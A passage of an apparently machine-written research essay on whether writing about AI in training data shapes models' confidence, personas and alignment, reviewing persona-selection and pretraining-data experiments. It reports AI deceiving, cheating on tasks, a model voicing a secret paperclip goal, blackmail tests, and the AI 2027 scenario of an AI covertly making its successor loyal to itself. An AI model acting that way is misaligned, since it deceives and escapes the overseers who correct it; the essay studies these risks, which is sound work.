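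As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. The list defines an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some directions correspond to concepts such as caution. Subtracting a token's activations before finetuning from its activations afterward shows what finetuning added.

If the model had learned an elaborate rule, the additions should vary with the text. In fact, they nearly all lay along one line, even in a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar that had nothing to do with the training. The change was close to

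$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $h$ is the original list of activations, $v$ is a fixed direction and $\alpha$ is a number that sets how far to move along it.

To check that the direction was responsible for the effect, Wang, Engels and colleagues trained a single direction $v$ from scratch, without finetuning. On the tasks where finetuning had generalised, this worked as well as finetuning or better. In one task, the model had learned to pick the safer of two options, without labels, and could afterwards describe itself as cautious. The words closest to the direction learned for this task included "cautious", "lowering" and the Chinese for "reduce".

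One proposed explanation is that the base model already represents caution as a direction that many of its other computations use. Training shifts the model along this direction because doing so improves its choices, and those other computations change too. On this account, the model would not need to recall a document about itself and draw a conclusion from it.

This less clearly applies to AI commentary, because all of these tasks trained the model on examples rather than on a description like Pangolin's. One task, in which the model had to report that it behaved differently after a trigger phrase, did not generalise under either method. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did study models trained on documents, and also found a constant shift. But the shift can reflect a topic more than a disposition. When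 they amplified it in a model trained on false facts about baking and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about cakes.

Minder and colleagues mostly removed the shift by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the documents. In pretraining, text about AI is always mixed with other text. A constant direction may therefore explain the laboratory results better than it explains any effect of real commentary.

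### From "LLMs never admit ignorance" to fewer abstentions

Imagine that a user asks for the birth year of an obscure nineteenth-century mayor. The model doesn't know, and would normally say so 30% of the time. For the sentence "LLMs never admit ignorance" to lower that figure, four things seem necessary:

1. The model has learned the sentence in a form that it can use.
2. It counts itself as an LLM.
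3. It recognises that it does not know the answer.
4. It can carry out the described behaviour, which here means giving an answer anyway.

The experiments most strongly support the claim that models learn the complaint itself. Models learn descriptions easily when the wording varies, and this complaint is worded in many ways. But a model that learns a statement may not act on it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), for example, reports that about 56,000 documents presenting a bad habit as harmless did not prevent the habit's wider effects.

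Evidence that the model counts itself as an LLM is more indirect. Most of the experiments tell the model which chatbot it is by naming the chatbot in the prompt. The type-hint documents come closest to avoiding this, since they describe language models in general. An assistant may apply such a description to itself because of the character it has learned to play.

None of the experiments tests whether a model can act on a description by recognising its own ignorance. Baek and colleagues' models could tell which condition they were in from the style of the prompt, but a question about a mayor doesn't show whether a particular model knows the answer. The model may hold that information internally, since base models' token confidence is fairly well calibrated. However, when models were asked to consider how serious a mistake would be, they made little use of even the confidence they had stated.

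The behaviour should be easy to carry out in this case because a language model can always produce a plausible year, whereas Aardvark's task required it to know calling codes.

If the constant-direction account is right, though, the model may not need to recognise its ignorance at all. "Never admit ignorance" has no exceptions, so a general push away from "I don't know" would be enough. Suppose that the push lowers the log-odds of abstaining by a fixed amount $b$ on every question:

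$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - b,$$

where $p$ is the old probability of abstaining and $p'$ the new one. With $b = 1$ (an invented value), abstention on the mayor's birth year falls from 30% to 14%. On a question where the model would have abstained 90% of the time, it falls to 77%.

The opposite message would be harder to act on, because "LLMs say so when they don't know" is useful only to a model that can detect which questions it can't answer correctly. A general push toward "I don't know" would make the model abstain more often on questions it could have answered correctly. Commentary may therefore reduce how often models abstain more easily than it helps them abstain on the right questions. This is an inference from the mechanism, and the experiments above did not measure abstention.

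### Why "overconfident" may transfer less readily than "answers in German"

A single reply is enough to tell whether a model is answering in German. Overconfidence also depends on how often the model is right, which a single reply can't show. To deliberately match a description of itself as overconfident, a model would need some idea of its own accuracy. It would more probably just sound surer, and whether that made it overconfident would depend on how hard the questions were.

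The word also doesn't specify a behavior. A model could state higher numbers, drop its hedges, answer when it should abstain, or defend a mistake when a user objects. Different texts emphasize different behaviors, so training on all of them might push a model weakly toward several at once.

On the other hand, Sheshadri and colleagues did produce flattery, which is a vague instruction on its own, but their documents made it specific. They started each set from about ten key facts about how the habit showed itself, generated tens of thousands of documents from those facts, and named the model in the prompt. The constant-direction results also suggest that a broad trait may transfer easily if the model already represents it as a single concept, as Gemma seems to do with caution. A confident tone could well be such a concept, but confidence beyond what a model's accuracy warrants is less likely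 to be one, because it depends on how often that particular model is right.

Commentary about uncertainty probably changes behaviour most when it is most specific. For example, "chatbots invent references" describes an act that a model can perform without knowing anything about its own accuracy. Sheshadri and colleagues used documents to produce a narrower version of this habit, among other habits.

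## Why the Assistant applies descriptions of AI to itself

In experiments on out-of-context learning, researchers usually named the chatbot in the prompt, but general commentary about AI doesn't name the model that is later trained on it. The third premise therefore depends on some other reason why a model would apply such text to itself. One proposal is that post-training teaches the model to play an AI character, and the model fills in the rest of the character from text about AIs in its training data.

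### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) starts from the point that predicting text often requires modelling people. In one example, Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a model has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. By the end of pretraining, the model can simulate a huge range of personas, including real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems.

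A base model can act as a crude assistant if someone gives it a transcript of a conversation between a user and an "Assistant" and lets it write the Assistant's next line. Post-training makes those lines more helpful and accurate. According to Marks and colleagues, it does so mainly by refining the model's picture of the Assistant character. On this account, the user is talking to the Assistant, and the model is more like the author who writes the Assistant's lines.

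One of the first things a model learns in post-training is that the Assistant is an AI. If the model treats the Assistant as a character, text about AIs becomes relevant to predicting how the Assistant will behave, much as knowledge about surgeons helps a reader who learns that a character is a surgeon. Marks and colleagues worry that the Terminator and HAL 9000 could serve as role models for the Assistant. Complaints about overconfident chatbots could influence the model's picture of the Assistant in the same way.

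Marks and colleagues credit the general idea to others, including the pseudonymous writers janus, who described language models as simulators in 2022, and nostalgebraist, who wrote the 2025 essay "the void". Their own contribution is to name the idea, state it more exactly and collect the evidence. They also limit the idea by allowing that the model can learn new skills in post-training, such as the syntax for calling tools, and that the Assistant need not be the same character in every conversation.

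### Two candidates for the Assistant

The forum version of Marks and colleagues' post, *the persona selection model*, puts the idea in Bayesian terms. Pretraining leaves the model with many hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, some more probable than others. Each post-training example pairs an input with a reply. Training on it raises the probability of the hypotheses under which the Assistant would give that reply and lowers the probability of the rest.

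Suppose there are only two hypotheses: the Assistant is a careful expert ($E$) or an overconfident chatbot ($C$). Bayes' rule gives the new odds as

$$\frac{P(E \mid x, y)}{P(C \mid x, y)} = \frac{P(E)}{P(C)} \times \frac{P(y \mid x, E)}{P(y \mid x, C)}.$$

The numbers in this example are invented. At first the model has learned only that the Assistant is helpful, and the odds are 4 to 1 that the Assistant is a careful expert rather than an overconfident chatbot. The model then learns that the Assistant is an AI. The chatbot is always an AI, but only one in eight of the careful experts in the training text is, so the odds fall by a factor of eight. The Assistant then hedges in two post-training examples. The expert would hedge 60% of the time and the chatbot 20%, so each example triples the odds. On one hard question, the expert would state 60% confidence and the chatbot 90%.

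| What the model has learned | Odds, expert to chatbot | Probability of chatbot | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Assistant is helpful | 4 to 1 | 20% | 66% |
| The Assistant is an AI | 1 to 2 | 67% | 80% |
| It hedged once | 3 to 2 | 40% | 72% |
| It hedged twice | 9 to 2 | 18% | 65% |

Commentary matters at the second step. If half of the careful experts in the training text were AIs, learning that the Assistant is an AI would leave the odds at 2 to 1 in favour of the expert and average stated confidence at 70% instead of 80%.

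Post-training can also make the chatbot persona more likely. If the first example had shown a confident reply, which the chatbot gives 80% of the time and the expert 40%, the odds of the expert over the chatbot would have moved from 1:2 to 1:4. Commentary can have the same effect, so a model's overconfidence doesn't by itself show which of the two caused it.

The arithmetic also suggests a limit on the hypothesis. After ten hedged replies, the probability of the chatbot is below 0.01% whichever corpus the model started from. If models really updated like this, thousands of post-training examples would settle any trait they bear on, and commentary would matter mainly for traits that the examples don't address or show inconsistently. Real training is messier, and Marks and colleagues consider the strict view that finetuning is simply Bayesian conditioning somewhat too strong for the evidence.

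The looser version does explain some odd results. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, a model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, and said that the United States had 38 states. A person who uses those bird names is more likely to be writing at that time. They explain the Pangolin result in a similar way, treating a statement about an assistant as further evidence about its character.

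### Paperclips and persona vectors

A test on Claude Opus 4 provides evidence that the Assistant borrows from AI characters. Marks and colleagues asked the model what made it different from other AI assistants, and they wrote the start of its private reasoning, "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that wants to fill the world with paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged this goal, so the model presumably took it from AI characters in its pretraining text. In the same completion, the model then told the user that it was willing to "admit uncertainty when I have it".

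This leading prompt forced the model to supply a secret goal, so the answer is not evidence that Claude has one. But it does suggest what the model draws on when it has to invent a detail about the Assistant. Answering "How often are you wrong?" may also require a detail that post-training never settled. If so, commentary about chatbots is an obvious source.

Some evidence also comes from inside models. Marks and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which internal representations of chatbots, such as Amazon's Alexa, were often active while a model answered users. They also describe work by Chen and others (2025) on persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as a "propensity to hallucinate". Pushing the activations along a vector produces the corresponding behaviour. Training data, a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation)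 or examples of the trait can also move a model along the vector.

The hallucination vector is the closest link between personas and unreliable answers, because it represents inventing facts as a trait that a character can have more or less of, like flattery. But a model might learn that chatbots hallucinate without its activations shifting along the vector. Researchers could test this by training a model on complaints about hallucination that contain no examples of it, and measuring its activations along the vector before and after.

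### Consultants or chatbots?

The Assistant might also take its character mostly from people. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. In all three models, the direction along which the roles differed most ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The default Assistant was close to the professional end. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as

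$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}},$$

where $\bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}}$ is the average activation when the model answers as itself and $\bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$ is the average over the roles that it fully played.

To test whether this axis already had meaning before post-training, the researchers extracted it from the post-trained versions of two models and pushed the base versions along it. At each strength, they had the base models complete openings such as "My job is to" 400 times. Pushing toward the Assistant end produced more completions about therapists and consultants and fewer about people with a religious purpose. Anthropic also reports in its summary that the axes extracted from the base and post-trained models looked very similar.

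This is good evidence that post-training builds on characters the model has already learned, as in the persona selection model. But the characters at that end of the axis in base models are helpful humans, and Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training adds the link with being an AI. If so, the Assistant may have learned how to handle doubt from consultants and coaches, and commentary about chatbots may have had little influence. The traits closest to the default Assistant fit this reading. In Gemma, they included "calm" and "methodical", which are a poor match for the chatbot people complain about.

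Assistants also sometimes describe themselves as human. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Anthropic's *The persona selection model* recounts another case, in which Claude told staff that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

Marks and colleagues accept that many of the personas a model draws on are human, but argue that some are AI systems, as the paperclip answer and the chatbot patterns suggest. They add that each generation of chatbots learns more about what an AI assistant is from text about the previous one. If so, the AI share of these personas should grow, and Lu and colleagues' results could already understate it, since their study included no frontier models and no models that reason at length.

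Perhaps a model takes its manner from human professionals and its facts about itself from text about AI. Commentary would then influence how the Assistant answers "Are you reliable?" more than how sure it sounds when naming the capital of Equatorial Guinea. That would favour the weak version of the hypothesis, but none of these studies tested this division directly.

### When the Assistant stops hedging

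Models can move along the axis during a conversation. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns and found that coding and writing tasks kept models close to the Assistant end. Models moved away from it in emotional conversations, in philosophical discussions about AI, and when users pressed them to reflect on their own workings, for example by complaining that the model was "still hedging". The content of the latest user message strongly predicted where the next reply would fall on the axis.

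In one conversation, a simulated user insisted that Qwen 3 32B was conscious. Qwen hedged at first, saying "I am not aware in the way you are". As its activations moved away from the Assistant end of the axis, it stopped hedging and eventually called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". Lu and colleagues then replayed the user's messages while holding the activations within their normal range on the axis, and Qwen hedged throughout.

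So a model's persona can affect how much doubt it expresses, at least about its own consciousness. This complicates the study of self-description, because a researcher who questions a model closely about its uncertainty may move it away from the persona that answers ordinary questions. That could be one reason Contreras found so little connection between models' self-descriptions and how they wrote, although Contreras's questionnaire was much milder than the conversation with Qwen.

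### Playing an expert and playing a layman

If confidence is partly a trait of the character, it should change when the model plays a different character. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* with Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all from 2024. Each model answered science questions in sets of ten as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. In a separate prompt, it estimated how many of the ten that person would get right.

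Xu and colleagues compared these estimates with the model's estimates for itself:

$$\text{overplacement} = (\text{conf}_{\text{role}} - \text{acc}_{\text{role}}) - (\text{conf}_{\text{self}} - \text{acc}_{\text{self}}),$$

where conf is the expected share of right answers and acc is the actual share. Suppose a model expects an expert to get nine right and itself to get seven, but scores six both times (invented figures). Its overplacement is then (0.9 − 0.6) − (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.2. In all three models the score was clearly positive for experts and clearly negative for laymen, while accuracy stayed about the same whichever role the model played.

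The wording of the prompt weakens this result. To measure confidence, Xu and colleagues asked the model how many questions "A", an expert in the subject, could answer. Expecting a real expert to do well is reasonable, so the model's only mistake was that it could not answer like one when told to.

The paper's second experiment avoids the problem because the prompt told the model that "you" belong to a certain race, gender and age group, then asked how many questions "you" can answer. Llama and Claude underestimated their scores under every persona, more so as women than as men, and were less confident as people aged 18–24 or over 55 than as people in between. Their accuracy stayed about the same. GPT-4o's confidence hardly varied with the persona. The paper contradicts itself on race, describing an Asian persona as more confident than the others in one place and as underconfident in another.

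Stated confidence can evidently follow a stereotype without any change in the model's knowledge, though the effect was mostly absent in one of the three models. It also depends on much simpler things, such as how the model is asked for it. With no persona, GPT-4o stated an average confidence of 87% on 100 short factual questions when it gave its confidence along with its answers, and got 31% right. When Xu and colleagues asked it to estimate its score separately, without answering, its estimate was 25%, and its actual score was 36%.

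*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that cues about attitude in the prompt consistently raised the confidence models stated, and could weaken the link between that confidence and the models' internal probabilities. Telling models to make the two match had no significant effect.

However, a role may not push every expression of uncertainty in the same direction. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found that expert roles encouraged more cautious language. This can be consistent with Xu and colleagues' result, since real experts often know more and qualify more. A persona could therefore raise a model's stated numerical confidence while adding hedges to its prose.

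Xu and colleagues did not ask the models to play an AI. Comparing the prompts "you are a careful human expert" and "you are a typical AI chatbot" would be easy and would show whether the second label alone makes a model sound surer.

### "I don't know" and "I can't say"

The persona selection model also affects how developers teach a model to decline questions. Marks and colleagues recommend asking of each training example what sort of person would give that reply. Suppose a developer wants a model to keep its system prompt secret. The developer could train it to say "I do not have a system prompt", or to say that it cannot disclose what the prompt contains. The first reply is a lie, and Marks and colleagues predict that training on it would make the Assistant more willing to lie in general.

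Marks and colleagues discuss this under the heading "'I don't know' vs. 'I can't say'", and their argument extends to abstention. If a developer trains a model to claim ignorance of subjects that it merely wants the model to avoid, the model gets evidence that the Assistant sometimes says "I don't know" when it does know. A character that does this may also be more willing to claim knowledge it lacks. Marks and colleagues present their argument as a prediction and report no experiment testing it.

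Marks and colleagues consider training a model to give a stock disclaimer that the status of AI emotions is unclear and that its developer trained it to give this answer. No ordinary character talks like that, so they can't tell what else the model would learn from this training. They suggest first teaching the model that developers train AIs to respond this way, and why. By the same logic, public explanations of why chatbots warn users about mistakes could affect whether a model learns to treat its own warnings as sincere or as a formality.

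Marks and colleagues also say that some traits developers might want are rare in fiction, including "genuine uncertainty about one's own nature". They would like developers to add characters with these traits to the training data. Uncertainty about one's own nature is different from doubt about an answer. People in books and on forums often say "I don't know", so a model has plenty of examples of ordinary ignorance to draw on, even if few come from AIs.

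### Behaviour that no persona explains

Even a complete description of the Assistant might not explain everything an AI system does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on what else might be involved. At one extreme, the model is an alien agent that has its own aims and only plays the part of the Assistant. People often draw it as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a simulation and has no aims. In the intermediate "router" view, a simple mechanism chooses which persona to run.

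A router, a mechanism that chooses which character a model plays, could let the model feign ignorance. For example, a model might be able to play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If a developer trains it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to play an Alice who lies. Or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob really doesn't know about them, so no character is lying, but the model is still withholding something it could have said. Studying the Assistant's honesty would not reveal this.

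An experiment with coin flips shows that post-training affects more than what the model writes as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip decided between a task that Claude likes and a harmful one that it dislikes. Although Claude was completing the user's words rather than replying as the Assistant, it wrote "heads", which led to the task it likes, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances over 50 versions of the test. One explanation is that an agent distinct from the Assistant plays the character and has its own preferences. Another is that the Assistant's traits carry over to every character the model writes. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence settles the matter.

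They can partly reply that post-training seems to add very little that is new inside a model. In one study they cite, fewer than 1% of the features identified were specific to the post-trained model. However, such features often concern refusals and responses to false information, which are closely related to abstention. Saying "I don't know" could therefore depend more on what post-training adds, and less on any persona from the web, than the overall figure suggests.

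### Could the account explain anything?

In the comments on *the persona selection model*, one reader objected that the account would have fitted most of the evidence equally well if the results had been the opposite. The reader cited a well-known experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain this result by saying that someone who slips security holes into code is more likely to be malicious. But most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who don't know better, so the reader argued that the account could also have explained the model staying harmless.

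One of the post's authors replied that the training examples did not look like honest mistakes, estimating that about a sixth of them added an unrequested command that gives every user full access to a file. The author also argued that base rates don't matter, because the test is whether malicious behaviour becomes more common than before training. The reader disagreed about how suspicious the code looked, but conceded that the result with the bird names would be harder to explain in reverse.

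The reply is fairly convincing for these two experiments, but the worry is fair. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out in its reasoning that this was correct, told the user it was incorrect, and then corrected itself, which few people would do. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying and failing to play a consistent character. That may be right, but an account is hard to refute if it can attribute unhumanlike behaviour to poor acting.

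The problem is acute for confidence. If a model trained on complaints about overconfident chatbots became more confident, one could say it had adopted the persona in the complaints. If it became more cautious, one could say it was playing a conscientious assistant who had heeded them. The reader asked for surprising predictions made in advance, which seem feasible here. Before training a model on the complaints, researchers could prompt it to play each candidate persona, record the confidence it states in each role, and commit to a prediction about which persona the complaints will bring out.

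## Pretraining experiments that vary what is said about AI

If a model builds the Assistant partly from text about AI, changing that text should change the Assistant. The pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues is the best test so far of this idea and of whether the effect survives post-training. However, it concerns harmful choices, and nobody seems to have run the same experiment on uncertainty.

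### Turner's argument

Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, had called for experiments on this question the year before. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025), he wrote that when a powerful model learns to predict a blog post about how powerful models will probably have bad goals, it becomes more likely to adopt bad goals. Turner wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models first, then compare remedies on a small scale and, if the results held up, get an AI company to try the remedies on a large scale.

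Much of the evidence at the time was circumstantial. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes Turner as calling the effect "pretty hypothetical", although he thought the mechanism was probably real. He had noticed that the misbehaviour researchers find in models closely matches what earlier blog posts and papers predicted. The writers may have been right, their writing may have caused the behaviour, or researchers may look only for the behaviour they already expect.

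The same article describes a more specific case. Anthropic reported that during training Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's research, probably because its training data included published transcripts from that research. But these transcripts show the behaviour itself, so the model may have copied an example rather than acted on a description.

### Four models and 4,174 dilemmas

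Tice and colleagues' models have 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and 50 billion tokens in midtraining, including a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to familiarise it with the test format. Training one model from start to finish cost about $35,000.

Tice and colleagues trained the baseline model on unfiltered web text. For the filtered model, they removed the pages that their filter flagged and repeated other pages to replace them. They trained the other two models on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the training data (5 billion tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining). These documents described AIs choosing harmful actions for one model and AIs choosing well for the other.

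Language models wrote these documents as research papers, news reports, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film synopses. Each describes a specific situation an AI faces, the action it takes, and why it rejects the alternative. They are therefore closer to case reports than to general complaints such as "chatbots bluff".

The test consists of 4,174 short scenarios that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts on AI safety. Each scenario offers two possible actions. One comes from *AI 2027*, a well-known story about how AI might escape human control. The prompt tells the model it is an AI designing its own successor. It can give the successor the goals that its developers specified, or make the successor loyal to its own values while appearing to follow the specification. The model answers with a letter. Tice and colleagues put each question in eight formats, half of them with the options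 swapped.

For 2,671 of the scenarios, the training documents included about 2,800 accounts of an AI facing a similar choice. The remaining 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether a model learned more than the right answers to particular dilemmas. The table gives the share of harmful choices before post-training.

| Base model | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
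|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Negative text added | 51% | 40% |
| Positive text added | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would score 50%. The baseline therefore picked the better action only slightly more often than chance, and the model trained on negative text picked it about half the time on the matched questions. Positive text had a much larger effect, which held on the textbook questions.

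The filtered model is the most relevant to the hypothesis because only it shows the effect of removing what people really wrote. Removing that text lowered harmful choices by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. But the filter also removed a lot of writing on biology, software and the military, so the difference may not be entirely due to descriptions of AI. When told it was an AI and given a personality questionnaire, the filtered model gave more manipulative and callous answers than the baseline did. Tice and colleagues suspect that it had learned little about how an AI should behave, and that this moved its answers closer to chance. O'Brien, a co-author of the study, has since described the benefit of filtering as modest and that of positive documents as far larger.

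The kind of positive text also mattered. Tice and colleagues also tried adding about 880 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. These stories had much less effect than the documents about specific dilemmas. Most of the text in fiction is plot and scenery, and the dilemmas were also much closer to the test. If the same holds for how models describe their uncertainty, stories about characters like HAL 9000 and C-3PO probably matter less than articles that state directly how chatbots behave.

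### Adding the text late, and post-training

Tice and colleagues also trained versions that received the synthetic documents only near the end. Some received 500 million tokens of them during midtraining, and others received the same amount in an extra one-billion-token stage after midtraining.

They then gave all the models the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and more than 250,000 pairs of better and worse replies. They left out reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model's own good replies. The next table gives the percentage of harmful choices before and after post-training. In both cases, a prompt told the model that it is an AI.

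| Model | Matched, before | Matched, after | Unmatched, before | Unmatched, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 41.0 | 39.6 | 38.8 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 31.4 | 21.7 | 25.7 |
| Negative text throughout | 50.8 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 19.1 |
| Negative text in midtraining | 67.2 | 46.8 | 59.8 | 41.3 |
| Negative text in extra stage | 73.5 | 47.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 |
| Positive text throughout | 9.2 | 12.4 | 5.9 | 9.6 |
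| Positive text in midtraining | 6.0 | 20.2 | 4.3 | 19.9 |
| Positive text in extra stage | 0.9 | 14.4 | 0.6 | 13.5 |

In base models, the documents added late in training had a larger effect than about ten times as many documents spread throughout training. Post-training then narrowed the range of the models' scores on matched questions from 1–74% to 12–48%. The models trained on positive text became slightly or considerably worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety examples in post-training, which mostly taught the models to refuse dangerous or toxic requests and had little to do with deception or seeking power.

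One way to measure how much of an effect survives is to divide a model's distance from the baseline after post-training by its distance before:

$$r = \frac{m_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{after}}}{m_{\text{before}} - b_{\text{before}}},$$

where $m$ is the model's rate of harmful choices and $b$ is the baseline's. On matched questions, $r$ is 0.81 for positive text throughout, 0.70 for filtering, and about 0.25 for negative text added late. So for this kind of behaviour the fourth premise holds, at least in part.

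These figures depend heavily on the prompt. When the prompt did not mention AI, the post-trained baseline's rate of harmful choices fell from 41.0% to 34.9%, while the filtered model's rate hardly changed (31.4% to 30.8%). For filtering, $r$ falls to 0.30. This is consistent with ordinary web text having linked the word "AI" with bad behaviour and the filter having removed the link.

However, when Tice and colleagues ran the same test on three models from other developers, the words "You are an AI assistant" had the opposite effect. Harmful choices fell from 44% to 30% in Llama 2, from 17% to 13% in OLMo 2 and from 15% to 14% in OLMo 3. Those models presumably also learned from plenty of ordinary text about AI, so how a model interprets the label seems to depend at least as much on post-training as on web text.

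Further training on multiple-choice questions and Python code left the rates close to their post-training levels. Tice and colleagues had reported in a December 2025 draft that some models moved back toward their earlier rates, but they withdrew that result after a larger test and wrote that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves". However, finetuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips made all four main models broadly misaligned, including the one trained on positive text.

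The added documents also slightly lowered scores on seven tests of ability. The average fell from 0.49 to 0.45 with positive text throughout, and to 0.47 with positive text added late. The largest falls were on two reasoning tests, from 0.85 to 0.74 and from 0.66 to 0.55. Negative text throughout lowered the average to 0.46, so the positive content was probably not the cause. A drop of this size would matter more in a study of uncertainty, because a model whose accuracy falls while its confidence stays the same becomes more overconfident, whatever the documents say about AI.

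### Two awkward results

Two results do not fit the simple idea that a model comes to behave like the AI described in its training text. Negative text throughout training made no difference on the unmatched questions (40% with or without it). After post-training, the model trained on that text made fewer harmful choices than the baseline and even the filtered model.

Timing explains part of this. When Tice and colleagues added negative text late, its effect did carry over to the unmatched questions, where the base models chose harmful actions 60% to 68% of the time. Those models also stayed worse than the baseline after post-training. The model trained with negative text throughout may have been more misaligned earlier, since its rate of harmful choices dropped substantially early in midtraining. Negative documents were still as common as before, and Tice and colleagues could not explain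 the drop.

Another explanation they suggest for the improvement after post-training is that a clear idea of misaligned AI may make a model easier to align. Other researchers have found that some toxic text in pretraining makes toxicity easier to remove later, apparently because the model learns to represent it more clearly. But the models given negative text late in training did not benefit, which counts against this explanation unless such an idea takes a long time to form.

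The 14-point gap on matched questions could also be due to chance. Tice and colleagues could train each model only once, so their error bars reflect variation between prompts but not between training runs of the same model. The gap looks large for an accident, but without repeated runs nobody can say how large a gap chance could produce.

Real commentary about chatbots is spread through pretraining, and the experimental condition most like this had the weakest and strangest results. Based on these results, years of complaints about bluffing could make a model bluff slightly more or make bluffing easier to train away.

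### The objection that post-training matters more

Readers told the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, that publishing such stories might help make them true. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the group's reply, argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's values. It notes that Claude does not behave like the Terminator and seems to share its developer's interest in altruism and animal rights, which most writers on the internet do not. The group also expected post-training on reasoning to grow from 1–10% of computing power to about half by 2026, and thought the influence of post-training would probably grow too.

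AI Futures Project's main evidence is a 2025 experiment at Anthropic by Hu and others. They finetuned one copy of Claude on invented documents saying that Claude constantly cheats on its tasks, and another on documents saying that it never does. The first copy cheated more. Post-training that addressed the model's behaviour removed most of the difference, while training that taught only the format of answers left some of it. AI Futures Project concedes that a slight increase in cheating remained in one condition, and the experimenters did not explain it.

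Tice and colleagues' results partly support the objection. When told that they were AI assistants, the two OLMo models made harmful choices 13% to 14% of the time, about the same as the model with positive text throughout, even though they had been given no special documents. They had other advantages, including much higher scores on mathematics. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, GPT-5.2 chose the harmful action less than 1% of the time, despite whatever it had absorbed from stories about evil machines.

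But post-training alone doesn't seem to explain the outcome, since identical post-training left one model at 12% and another at 41%. Documents can also change what later training teaches. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how they were meant to behave, then gave them identical finetuning, and the models came to hold different values. However, *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that when researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents and then on conversations, the conversations were effective at making the traits hold up in unfamiliar situations.

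These findings conflict less than they seem to. The effect mostly went away after Hu and others' post-training, which dealt with the behaviour that the documents described, but it mostly stayed after Tice and colleagues' post-training, which mostly dealt with something else. One reader of the AI Futures Project's essay suggested similarly in a comment that a model falls back on characters from pretraining in situations far from anything post-training covered.

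### A larger model

Tice and colleagues' study used no reinforcement learning, while frontier models go through a great deal of it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment that added it. Researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models from 2025, and finetuned one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' positive documents and another on 230,000 of the negative ones. A third copy got neither. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training that might hide the effect.

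On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but they differed less than the small models did and all behaved much better. The differences were even smaller on the textbook questions. On five of seven conversation tests, the copies given positive and negative documents scored about the same. The copy given positive documents did better on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, and the copy given negative documents did better on a set of prompts about human well-being. The copies did not differ significantly on average in tests where the model acted as an agent. Further reinforcement learning generally changed the scores more than the documents had.

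Surprisingly, models trained on either kind of document behaved as well as or better than the copy trained on neither in every conversation test. OpenAI suggests that any text about misaligned AI, whatever the AI in it decides, makes the issue more prominent to the model, which then learns good behaviour faster from reinforcement learning. This could also explain why the small model improved after negative text, although that model had no reinforcement learning. If the explanation is right, how much is written about a fault could matter more than whether the writing says that AIs have it.

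One of the conversation tests counted factual hallucinations together with other bad replies, such as harmful advice and insecure code. This was the closest either study came to measuring how a model handles uncertainty, and the two sets of documents made little difference to the results. The evidence is weak, because the test did not separate hallucinations from the other bad replies and none of the documents was about making things up.

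OpenAI's result casts serious doubt on applying Tice and colleagues' numbers to current products. It doesn't cleanly refute their work, because OpenAI added the documents only after pretraining and used about 340 million tokens, less than a tenth of what Tice and colleagues' main models received. The OpenAI researchers say they may have used too little data or added it too late.

### Performing for researchers

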